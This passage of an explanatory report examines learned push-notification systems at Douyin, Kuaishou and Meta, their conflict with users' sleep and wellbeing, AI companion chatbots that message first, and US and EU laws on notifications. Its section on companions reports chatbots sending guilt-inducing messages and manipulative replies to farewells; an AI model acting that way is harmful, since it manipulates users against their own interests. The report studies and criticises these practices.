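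STEPS therefore reduced the heaviest notification loads but also sent notifications to some people who would otherwise have received few or none that day. More of its planned checks ended in a notification, which Zhang and colleagues consider the main reason for the increase in active days.

The execution model approved more notifications as the day went on for people who usually opened Douyin but hadn't yet done so that day, with the largest increase in the evening. These people might have been about to miss a day, so a notification could still earn the reward for activity. Once someone has opened the app, another notification can't increase that day's activity reward, but it can still cause an opt-out. For people who rarely used the app, the model approved fewer notifications in the evening because they were unlikely to respond.

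A trial at a tax-filing app found a much larger fall in opt-outs, though from e-mail. Jeunen and Wheeler (2025), in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, split 6.4 million users equally between Aampe's learning system and the company's usual rule-based campaigns for two months. The learning system used Thompson sampling, as HeartSteps does, to choose when to contact people, through which channel and with which message. Its e-mails led to 21% fewer unsubscribes than the rule-based ones, after adjusting for the number of e-mails received. The system chose the wording as well as the timing, so the trial can't show which mattered. Users assigned to the learning system also filed their taxes earlier, but the other group had caught up by the deadline.

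### Repetition and machine-written text

A model trained on past behaviour tends to send more of whatever someone clicked before. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes how this can fill a person's notifications with news of one friend, or with stories when they would also have liked videos. Instagram now lowers the score of notifications that resemble recent ones:

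final score = predicted relevance × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the notification matches a recent one in some respect, such as its author or type, and 0 if it doesn't. Each w sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose a notification has a relevance of 0.10 but repeats a recent author (w = 0.4) and a recent type (w = 0.3). Its score falls to 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042, so a notification with a relevance of 0.05 and no repeats would rank above it. Meta reports fewer notifications and a higher click rate, but again gives no figures. It plans to strengthen the penalties when someone has received many notifications or several close together, and thinks language models could help reword notifications.

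Kuaishou already uses language models to write notifications. Its staff can write only a few thousand a day, while users upload hundreds of millions of videos or more. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao et al., 2026) describes how one model turns a video's images and speech into a written description. A second model uses the description to write several notifications in set styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. A third model compares them and picks the one likely to get the most clicks. It learned from A/B tests that compared two notifications for the same video, and it correctly predicts the winner about 74% of the time.

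The new text replaced the earlier machine-written text in 85.2% of notifications sent, and the click rate on those notifications rose by 14.08%. As in the delivery app's trial, use rose much less than clicks, with the number of daily users up by only 0.067%.

Fluent writing doesn't even guarantee more clicks. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes an earlier experiment at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, which used ChatGPT to write subject lines for e-mails about users' posts. Visits fell by 6.5% compared with simple rule-based subject lines, and by 2.8% when ChatGPT had to take its wording from the post. Visits rose, by 1%, only after Nextdoor added a model trained on clicks to evaluate the subject lines.

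Training the writing model on clicks is riskier than using clicks to choose between finished texts. Bie and colleagues found that clicks depend heavily on details such as celebrities' names and specific numbers. A model rewarded for clicks could learn to add such details whether or not they appear in the video. The researchers considered invented content unacceptable in notifications and held back this kind of training. Their selection model still favours the text people are most likely to click, but it can choose only from what the writing model has produced.

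Another Kuaishou system learns from what people do after they click. It chooses which video or creator to promote but doesn't write the notification text. In *HGenPush*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that training on clicks alone leads to clickbait, so they score each video a person watches after tapping a notification. Watching it properly adds 2 points and liking it adds 1 more, while closing it quickly subtracts 2, marking it as disliked subtracts 5 and reporting it subtracts 10. Adding these scores to training raised the rate at which people shared videos by 7.57% and the rate at which they finished them by 0.90%. The complete system raised the number of daily users by 0.181%.

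## Where engagement goals conflict with users' interests

Kuaishou's scores for what people do after a click are a better guide to what they want than clicks alone, but a video watched to the end at one in the morning still counts as a success. Platforms mostly reward activity and often count harm only when a user opts out, but a user can lose attention, sleep or time for years without opting out.

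### The conflict in numbers

Suppose a notification has a 2% chance of being useful, which gains the user 5 units, but always takes up 0.2 units of the user's attention. It also has a 10% chance of being opened, which gains the platform 1 unit, and a 0.01% chance of making the user opt out, which loses the platform 100 units.

user's gain = 0.02 × 5 − 0.2 = −0.1

platform's gain = 0.10 × 1 − 0.0001 × 100 = +0.09

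The platform benefits from sending the notification, even though it leaves the user slightly worse off. Twice as many of these notifications would have to be useful for the user to break even, and ten times as many would have to lead to an opt-out before the platform stopped benefiting.

At ten such notifications a day, the user loses 365 units in a year. About 69% of users would still have notifications on by then, so the platform would record no harm to most users. If they opted out, they would miss the one notification in fifty that is useful, and a loss of 0.2 units is easy to overlook. Opens are no better a guide than opt-outs, because even if people open every useful notification, four out of five opens are of notifications that weren't useful.

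A platform can make this mistake even if it only wants to make people happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Their model splits a person into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a thoughtful self, whose preferences count as what the person really wants. In the basic version,

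net benefit of a visit = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item, such as a video, on a scale where spending the same time on something else is worth 1. After each item, q is the chance that the person still wants more, and p is the chance that the item draws them into the next one without thinking. The first part of the formula is the gain from the items they want, and the second is the loss from the items they watch after they have had enough. The table shows an invented case with v = 2 and q = 80%.

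| Chance of continuing without thinking (p) | Items wanted | Extra items | Net benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | −4 |

Raising p from 50% to 80% makes visits 50% longer but only a quarter as valuable. When p is above about 83%, a visit does more harm than good, and a user who realises this will stay away altogether. That could explain why use of a platform can climb steadily before some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

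Longer visits can also be better. If p stays at 50% but better videos raise q to 87.5%, a visit again lasts nine items but is worth 7 units instead of 1. An A/B test that measured only the length of visits would give the same result for both changes.

In the model, the thoughtful self decides whether to open the app. People who tap notifications automatically may skip that decision and keep starting visits they would have chosen to avoid.

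### The case for restraint

Sending fewer notifications can benefit both the company and its users in the long run. If bad notifications eventually drive people away, a company that plans years ahead should want to avoid them out of self-interest.

A year-long test at Facebook supports this. Meta's data scientists described it in a post called "Notifications: why less is more", which *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes. Some users got only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. The post recommends, for example, sending those that a model predicts people would rate 5 out of 5 in a survey. These users' activity fell at first but slowly recovered, and after a year they were using Facebook more than they would have with the usual notifications. The data scientists also reported that the users were more satisfied.

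A short test would have led to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the change cut use by 1% at first, and the effect then rose at a constant rate to a 1% gain after a year. A one-month test would have shown an average loss of about 0.9%, and the later gains would have offset the early losses only at the end of the year. Twitter, Douyin and LinkedIn tested their learned policies for one to five weeks.

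The quoted passage doesn't give the number of users, the size of the changes or how Meta measured satisfaction. It also has no results for sleep, stress or regret, and it doesn't separate the effect of sending fewer notifications from that of choosing better ones. Smashing Magazine's *Design Guidelines For Better Notifications UX* (2025) cites the test in advising designers to start slowly. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is one result without published numbers.

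Meta also builds some restraint into its software. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, updated in March 2025, Facebook predicts how likely someone is to turn off push notifications, including in response to the next one it might send. It also predicts whether the person wants that notification. The signals Meta lists for this second prediction include how many notifications of the same type the person has clicked, how recently they used Facebook and what kind of device they have. None of the listed signals is a survey answer. A model could still predict survey answers from clicks, but Meta doesn't explain how it defines wanting a notification.

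Instagram penalizes repetitive notifications, which Meta warns can "feel spammy" and lead people to disable them. But the underlying models are still optimized for clicks and other measures such as time spent.

Both systems protect people from notifications that might make them leave. Someone who loses sleep but is unlikely to leave gets much less protection.

### More use and stronger habits

Facebook's data scientists treated the recovery in use as a sign that users were better off, but Meta's own research gives a reason to doubt this. In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Giving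 up Facebook for a week is a much bigger change than missing a few notifications, and the participants knew what they had given up. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that people who use Facebook more are better off.

Some of the extra use may be habit. People form a habit by repeating an action in response to the same cue until they do it without deciding to, and a notification can be that cue. In an experiment in the Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications*, 27% of people asked to install a news app with notifications used it at least daily, compared with 12% of those asked to install it without them. These figures are self-reported, and many people would welcome a daily news habit. Notifications aren't the only cue, though, since people in Dekker's trial checked their phones just as often without them.

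Better timing could strengthen an unwanted habit. Suppose someone is trying to stop scrolling in bed but still gives in at about 11:30 most nights. A model that predicts clicks would learn that 11:30 is the best time to notify them. A breakpoint detector might pick the same moment because it falls between the evening's last activity and sleep. Each tap would reinforce the habit and make the model more likely to choose that time again. This is a prediction that the published results from Yahoo! JAPAN, Twitter, Kuaishou and Douyin can't test, because they don't include a measure of compulsive use.

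Notifications can also discourage habitual phone use, at least briefly. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) tested alerts that showed people how much they were using their phones. Average use fell by 6% in the week with alerts, from 41.4 hours to 39.0, then rose to 42.4 hours in the week after the alerts stopped. The study compared people's use with their own earlier use, so an unusual week could account for some of the drop.

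### Young people, difficult times and late nights

In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Facebook's researchers compared survey answers with activity logs to find who was most at risk of problematic use. They counted use as problematic if the person blamed Facebook for serious harm, such as lost sleep or damaged relationships, and also felt either little control over their use or great concern about missing posts. About 3.1% of US users met this definition. People under 25 were almost twice as likely to meet it as older people, and people who had just been through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely as others.

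People with problematic Facebook use received 27.4% more notifications than similar users and responded to a larger share of them. They also spent 21.6% more time on the platform, so they received only about 5% more notifications per hour of use. The notifications may have encouraged the heavy use, or more active users may have had more friends posting and replying.

Whichever came first, a system that learns from clicks will tend to rate these people as its most responsive users. If someone opens more notifications after a breakup because they are lonely, the system counts the extra opens only as greater interest.

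Young people may also put up with more notifications before opting out. In the worked example, halving the chance of an opt-out would make it worth sending notifications with only a 0.5% chance of being opened, instead of 1%, though each one would still take as much of the user's attention. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General, which is suing Meta along with other states, quotes an internal plan to use "teens' higher tolerance for notifications to push retention and engagement". It also quotes an email in which Meta's vice president of analytics at the time wrote that "we have abused the notifications channel as a company".

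Lost sleep is the clearest example of a harm that opt-outs don't measure, because a notification opened at 1 a.m. earns the same reward as one opened at noon. Most of the research reviewed in *The Impact of Smartphone Use on Brain Function in Adolescence* links phone use to shorter sleep, although one study found longer sleep among teenagers who used their phones before bed. These findings don't show how much late-night use starts with a notification.

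*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by US school districts suing Meta, quotes the company's internal research on teenagers' late-night Instagram use. Of teenagers who used Instagram each week, 43.3% had at least one session between midnight and 4 a.m., and 4.6% had one every night. Among those who spent at least 25 minutes on Instagram every late night, more than a third of that use came in sessions that started within five minutes of a notification. The districts' lawyers write that the notifications caused this use, but the timing alone can't show that, because two friends already awake and messaging each other at 1 a.m. would also set off many notifications.

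The same brief quotes research that identified noon and 8 to 9 p.m. as "ideal times" to send push notifications. The districts point out that noon is in the middle of the school day.

Teenagers told Meta's researchers that they would "unanimously" use a feature that limited notifications to certain times. In 2023, Instagram introduced Quiet Mode, which silences late-night notifications, but users had to turn it on themselves. According to the districts' brief, 0.26% of Instagram users used it. An internal document shown at a trial in August 2026 put the figure at 8.7%, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. The two figures may cover different groups or dates.

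Even the higher figure is well below 100%, and the teenagers may have overstated their interest, as people often do in research interviews. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that the setting was hard to find and that leadership didn't approve turning it on by default for younger teenagers. He also said that having the safety features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, replied that use of such tools had since improved and that the company later turned them on by default in its accounts for teenagers. Those accounts now pause notifications overnight.

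Lawyers selected these documents to win a case, and Meta has called documents released earlier misleading. Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* reports this objection and also describes an audit that could have provided better evidence. In 2018, employees proposed auditing features that might "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors", and a planning document listed lost engagement as a possible trade-off. Meta never carried out the audit, though it says that other research on the subject led to changes in its products.

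### AI companions that message first

An AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, can make up a reason to message users at any time, while a social network needs something to notify them about, such as a friend's post.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes Meta's Omni project, which Business Insider first reported. The chatbots would follow up on earlier conversations without a prompt from the user. According to project guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, this would provide value for users and "help to improve re-engagement and user retention". The Decoder reported that a chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days, and then only once.

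Other companions have looser rules. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. The assistants needed a useful reason to message the user. One of them, Sentient, uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given its timing and the user's priorities. Miru, a companion, treats a long silence as a reason to send a greeting. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat runs the model after a period of silence and sends whatever it writes to the user's phone, unless the model produces a marker that means "do nothing".

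The systems also respond differently when a user turns down an approach. A companion called N.E.K.O waits longer before it next suggests a game. GAIA, an assistant, only instructs its model not to repeat declined offers, and the model may not comply. Miru writes the user's response into its record of the relationship, and Feng and colleagues found no code that lets the user see it. They didn't run any of the programs, and they couldn't inspect commercial apps, whose code is private.

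Messages from AI companions can be emotionally demanding. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 young adults described their romantic relationships with AI companions. While one woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent her notifications, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" Another suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, and also thought the companion might need company more than she did. The study can't show how common such messages are, because it had so few participants and the researchers found several of them through public posts about their relationships.

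A "thinking of you" message can lower opt-outs by making people feel guilty about leaving. Feng and colleagues suggest that declining such a message may feel like rebuffing someone, whereas dismissing a reminder just feels like turning off a feature. In the formula for the platform's gain, a lower chance of an opt-out increases the gain, even though the user may be more upset than before.

The evidence is stronger on what AI companions do when people try to leave a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) combined an audit of real conversations with four preregistered experiments. Across 1,200 farewells on six apps, 37% drew a manipulative reply, such as a claim to need the user (The Star, *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people*, 2025). These tactics raised activity after the goodbye by up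 to 14 times (Harvard Gazette, *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025). Those users were still in the chat, so a similar appeal in a notification hours later might work less well.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports that people answered 22.4% of a companion's 428 unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 72.6% of its replies. The gap is partly because someone who has just written is already holding the phone. The companion sent fewer than 1% of the more than 56,000 possible messages it generated. A rule against repeating a recent theme accounted for most of the blocked messages.

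Companion apps have less long-run reason for restraint than Facebook does. De Freitas and colleagues note that many of these apps have long sessions but lose a lot of their users over time. If 20% of users left every month regardless of what the app did, only about 7% would remain after a year. A benefit that took a year to appear, as Facebook's did, would then be worth little to the company.

Designers could remove some of this pressure. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, recommends that the chatbots let conversations end naturally and express no jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves. A chatbot could still send a reminder the user asked for.

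### Measuring what users gain

The simplest way to find out whether notifications are useful is to ask users to rate a random sample of them, including ones they ignored. In the worked example, the user breaks even when 4% are useful. If the true share is 2%, about 630 ratings would give an 80% chance of detecting that it is below 4%. A large platform could collect that many in an afternoon. However, people who answer surveys may be more patient with notifications than those who don't.

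The timing and content of the questions users are asked would matter. Someone who has just opened a video may be enjoying it, so asking the next morning whether they were glad they opened it would better capture what they think on reflection. Asking only whether time on the app is valuable could mislead. In Facebook's 2019 study, people with problematic use rated their time there as 9.1% more valuable than other users did. The study identified these people by asking about lost sleep and lack of control, and they would have looked satisfied if it had asked only about value.

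To test whether notifications disrupt sleep, a platform could hold all but urgent ones between midnight and 4 a.m. for a randomly chosen half of its users. If late-night use fell in that half, the notifications had been causing some of it. Otherwise, people were probably awake anyway. Instagram has already used a similar method, withholding story digests at random. Because phone activity is only a rough guide to sleep, the platform would also need to ask some users how they slept.

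Long-run control groups would reveal effects that take months to build up. A platform could send 1% of its users only a few well-chosen notifications for a year or more. It could regularly survey these users, and a similar group receiving ordinary notifications, about regret, sleep and their sense of control. It would need to keep surveying people who opted out or deleted the app, because excluding them would leave out some of the people notifications had harmed most. It should also report results separately for teenagers and for people who use the app late at night, because a small average benefit could hide harm to either group.

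For chatbots, developers can also check messages before anyone receives them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a language model to look for hooks such as cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and invitations to return that aren't tied to a task. However, its instructions make an exception if the user explicitly asked for a companion. That is reasonable for a user who wants a chatty friend, but it could also let a companion app pass the check while making people feel guilty for being away.

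Measuring harm changes little if the results don't affect what the platform sends. In an internal message quoted in the school districts' brief, a Meta employee complained that survey measures lacked "a level playing ground with behavioral metrics like sessions". A platform could instead include the user's gain or loss in the reward, multiplied by a weight w:

combined reward = platform's gain + w × user's gain = 0.09 − 0.1w

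The platform would send the notification from the worked example only if w, the weight it gives the user's loss, were below 0.9. With w at 0.5, it would send the notification even if it measured that loss accurately.

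## Laws and enforcement on notifications

A platform that gives little weight to harm to its users will keep sending harmful notifications unless sending them becomes illegal or expensive. California and New York have passed laws banning some notifications to minors during set hours. The European Union relies more on default settings and a duty to assess risks. As of December 2026, several of these measures are still in draft, in litigation or waiting to take effect.

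### Quiet hours in two states

California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, bars social media companies from sending notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The same restriction applies from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Protecting Our Kids From Social Media Addiction Act*. The law also requires consent for "addictive feeds", which select posts using data about the user.

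Until January 2027, SB 976 covers only users a platform knows to be minors. From then on, it covers everyone the platform hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult, so companies will need a way to check ages. The California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the state's rules on age checks and parental consent.

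New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, also from 2024, bans night-time notifications to under-18s without verifiable parental consent. The ban runs from midnight to 6 a.m., according to WAMC's *TikTok, Instagram may request selfie to verify age under proposed NY rules* (2025). The Act does not restrict notifications during the school day. The ban applies to notifications about a personalised feed, so a friend's private message could presumably still wake someone at 2 a.m.

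Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* reports that the state's attorney general released the final rules on 28 July 2026 and that they take effect on 25 January 2027. The rules cover platforms where personalised feeds are a significant part of the service.

### The court challenges

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to stop SB 976. At the end of 2024, Judge Edward Davila blocked the law's limits on notification hours but not its limits on feeds, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act*. Courts then suspended the whole law for a time while NetChoice appealed.

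Under the First Amendment, a state that restricts speech to protect children must show that the restriction fits that purpose. Davila found a poor fit because the notification limits covered some apps and not others. For example, ESPN could have alerted a child at night that a favourite team had won a championship, but Facebook could not have. Extending the limits to every app would remove that inconsistency but restrict much more speech, which is a different constitutional problem.

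Meta, Google and TikTok later brought their own cases. In August 2026 Davila again refused to block the feed limits, and described a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). The companies appealed (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). That dispute is about feeds, and the limits on notification hours appear to remain blocked.

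New York's version now faces a similar challenge. NetChoice sued in November 2026, arguing that the SAFE for Kids Act violates the First Amendment, and has asked the judge to block the rules on overnight alerts as well as those on feeds. It has also sued Vermont over a children's online law. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) covers both cases. New York's federal courts don't have to follow Davila, but his ESPN example could also be used against New York's law.

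### Speech, information and age checks

Opponents also argue that these laws keep information from teenagers. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) presents the argument of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law stops teenagers from receiving posts written by other users unless a parent agrees. In an October filing quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), California replied that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children".

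The argument about access to information is weaker for notifications than for feeds. Quiet hours don't remove anything from an app, and a teenager who is awake can still open it. The teenager loses only the prompt, for at most six hours overnight. That could matter if the notification is about a flood or a friend in distress, so a sensible rule would exempt emergencies and private messages.

In NetChoice's statement on the final rules, *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, vice president Amy Bos also argued that "New York doesn't need to replace parents". But both laws restrict the notifications only if a parent hasn't allowed them.

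Age checks are harder to defend because adults have to go through them too. New York will accept government identification, an image or video check, or a cross-check of email addresses and phone numbers, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026). If a platform had 10 million adult users and a selfie check wrongly classified 5% of them as minors, half a million people would have to provide more evidence or accept a teenager's settings. Many would put up with this if they only lost notifications after midnight, but the same check also determines who gets a personalised feed.

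New York regulates the quality of age checks without prescribing one technology. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes a framework for judging whether a method is accurate, reliable and protective of privacy. These standards may limit careless handling of identity documents, but they can't remove the basic trade-off, since a company needs some evidence of who is a minor to treat minors differently.

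### The Digital Services Act and the TikTok case

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, but it doesn't set fixed quiet hours. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how to meet this requirement. It recommended that platforms turn push notifications off by default for minors and never send them during core sleeping hours. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with the act.

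Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The main test of that duty for notifications is the case against TikTok. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA, as the European Commission (2026) confirmed in a reply to the European Parliament. The February announcement listed push notifications among the features at issue, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these features could harm people and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how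 often people open it.

Notification systems already record both of those signs. A platform that logs every open to predict the next one could hardly argue that it had no data on night-time use.

A preliminary finding is an accusation, not a ruling. TikTok rejects the findings and can inspect the Commission's file and reply. Notifications are also only one part of the design at issue, so even a final decision might not settle whether notifications alone would breach the act. In an earlier case, the Commission accepted a binding commitment from TikTok in August 2024 to withdraw a programme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos, but that case was not mainly about notifications.

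TikTok already had quiet hours. In 2021 it announced that it would stop sending push notifications at 9 p.m. to users aged 13 to 15 and at 10 p.m. to those aged 16 and 17. Those hours start earlier than either state's, but the Commission still found the overall design at fault, which suggests it thinks a quiet period can do little alone.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has taken a position on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

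Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let people turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so. Foreseeability matters for systems that learn when to send notifications. Nobody at a video app may have intended to notify people in bed, but if a model rewarded for clicks learns to send notifications at 11:30 p.m., the company could probably have foreseen it. Whether a court would call the resulting use compulsive is much less certain.

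Two less noticed provisions could also affect notifications. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects people from unfair practices that distort such decisions, so a company couldn't defend a misleading notification on the grounds that the user lost only time and no money. The proposal also bans interface designs that undermine compliance, which could cover an off switch hidden five menus deep.

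The proposal's biggest weakness is that users would have to find the switch. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal for leaving too much responsibility with users. Few people turned on Instagram's Quiet Mode themselves, which supports this criticism.

Other critics think the law goes too far. The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could also cover books and television. It is right that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, but the remedy for adults is modest. People who want their messages without the app's attempts to win them back may well want a switch to turn those attempts off, which a reader doesn't need for a novel that is hard to put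 down. If the Commission is wrong about compulsion, people who like the notifications can leave them on.

The Commission has proposed a separate KIDS Act for children. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals together would put the term "addictive design" into the operative text of EU law for the first time. Consumer groups mostly welcomed the Digital Fairness Act, although Euroconsumers warned that "strong rules only matter if they are properly enforced" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*).

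### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many notification systems use machine learning, so the ban might seem to cover them. It applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
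- Its aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A model that sends a truthful notification about a friend's video when the user is most likely to tap it would probably not meet the first condition. The user can see the notification and knows what tapping it does. Each notification also does little harm. Lawyers could argue that the harm adds up, since the act's recitals include harm that accumulates, but they would have to separate the sleep a person lost because of notifications from the sleep lost to everything else that keeps people on their phones. The recitals also exclude common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising.

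AI companions come closer to what the law prohibits. A chatbot that claims to be lonely and reproaches its user for spending time with a partner is using a false claim about itself to change the user's behavior. A regulator would still need to prove significant harm.

A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It applies even without a deceptive technique, but has the same threshold of significant harm. The Commission's 2025 guidelines include the example of a game that uses AI to give children unpredictable, personalised rewards that encourage compulsive play. The ban might also cover a notification system that learned to exploit teenagers' tolerance for interruptions, but the guidelines don't make that certain.

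### Messages from work

Right-to-disconnect laws deal with messages that arrive outside working hours. France has required larger employers to negotiate over this right since 2017. Employees in Australia have been allowed since August 2024 to refuse to read or answer such messages, unless refusing is unreasonable. Portugal generally requires employers to avoid contacting staff during their rest time.

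The Australian law protects employees who ignore a work message at 9 p.m., but the phone can still buzz and interrupt them. The protection could help with one drawback of batching notifications, which is that colleagues go on expecting quick replies.

There is little evidence on the effects of these laws. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, surveyed workers in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain for a 2023 report. Those whose companies had a right-to-disconnect policy reported better work–life balance and higher job satisfaction. But companies that adopt such policies may treat their staff better in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the policies caused the difference, let alone that they prevent burnout.

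### Comparing quiet hours, defaults and risk duties

| Approach | What it can prevent | How it can fail | Effect on sleep or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quiet hours | Notifications that wake minors or reach them in class | Companies send more just before midnight; minors pass as adults; parents consent without much thought | Unknown, since California's hours were blocked and New York's haven't started |
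| Protective defaults | Unwanted notifications to people who never change settings | Apps prompt users to turn notifications back on | Unknown for these defaults; in Dekker's trial, turning notifications off didn't reduce phone checking |
| Duty to assess risk | Harms that a rule about hours would miss, including those from timing and content | Companies choose weak measures of harm, and cases take years | Depends on the company's studies and on whether regulators make it act on them |

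Quiet hours are the easiest to enforce, because regulators can check compliance from a log of send times. They are also easy to work around legally. Suppose a platform allots a teenager ten notifications a day and, like Kuaishou, divides them in proportion to predicted clicks. It sends two after midnight, four in the evening and four during the rest of the day. If the law bans the first two and the quota stays at ten, the platform will use the same formula to send five in the evening and five during the rest of the day. Notifications no longer interrupt the teenager's sleep after midnight, but an extra one arrives around bedtime. A cap on the daily total would close this loophole, but neither state's notification rule includes one.

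The benefit after midnight may also be limited, because in Meta's research on teenagers, much of the heavy late-night Instagram use didn't start soon after a notification.

Defaults reach many more people than optional settings, and they leave users free to choose. But apps can weaken them by prompting users to switch notifications back on. According to Euronews, as reported by Stanciuc, the Digital Fairness Act's blacklist of banned designs would include nagging pop-ups, so an app that showed this prompt every day might break that rule.

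Of the three, only risk duties could cover the reward that a learning system is trained to maximise. A regulator could ask a platform what its model is built to increase, how heavily it penalises opt-outs and whether anyone has tested its effect on sleep. The Commission has started to take this approach in the TikTok case, but it has required a long investigation into a single company.

If the courts let New York's rules take effect on 25 January 2027, researchers could measure one of these effects by tracking teenagers' sleep there and in a neighbouring state before and after that date. However, the limits on feeds begin on the same day, so better sleep could just as easily come from those limits as from fewer night-time notifications. Separating the two would require a randomised test that held back night-time notifications and left feeds unchanged.
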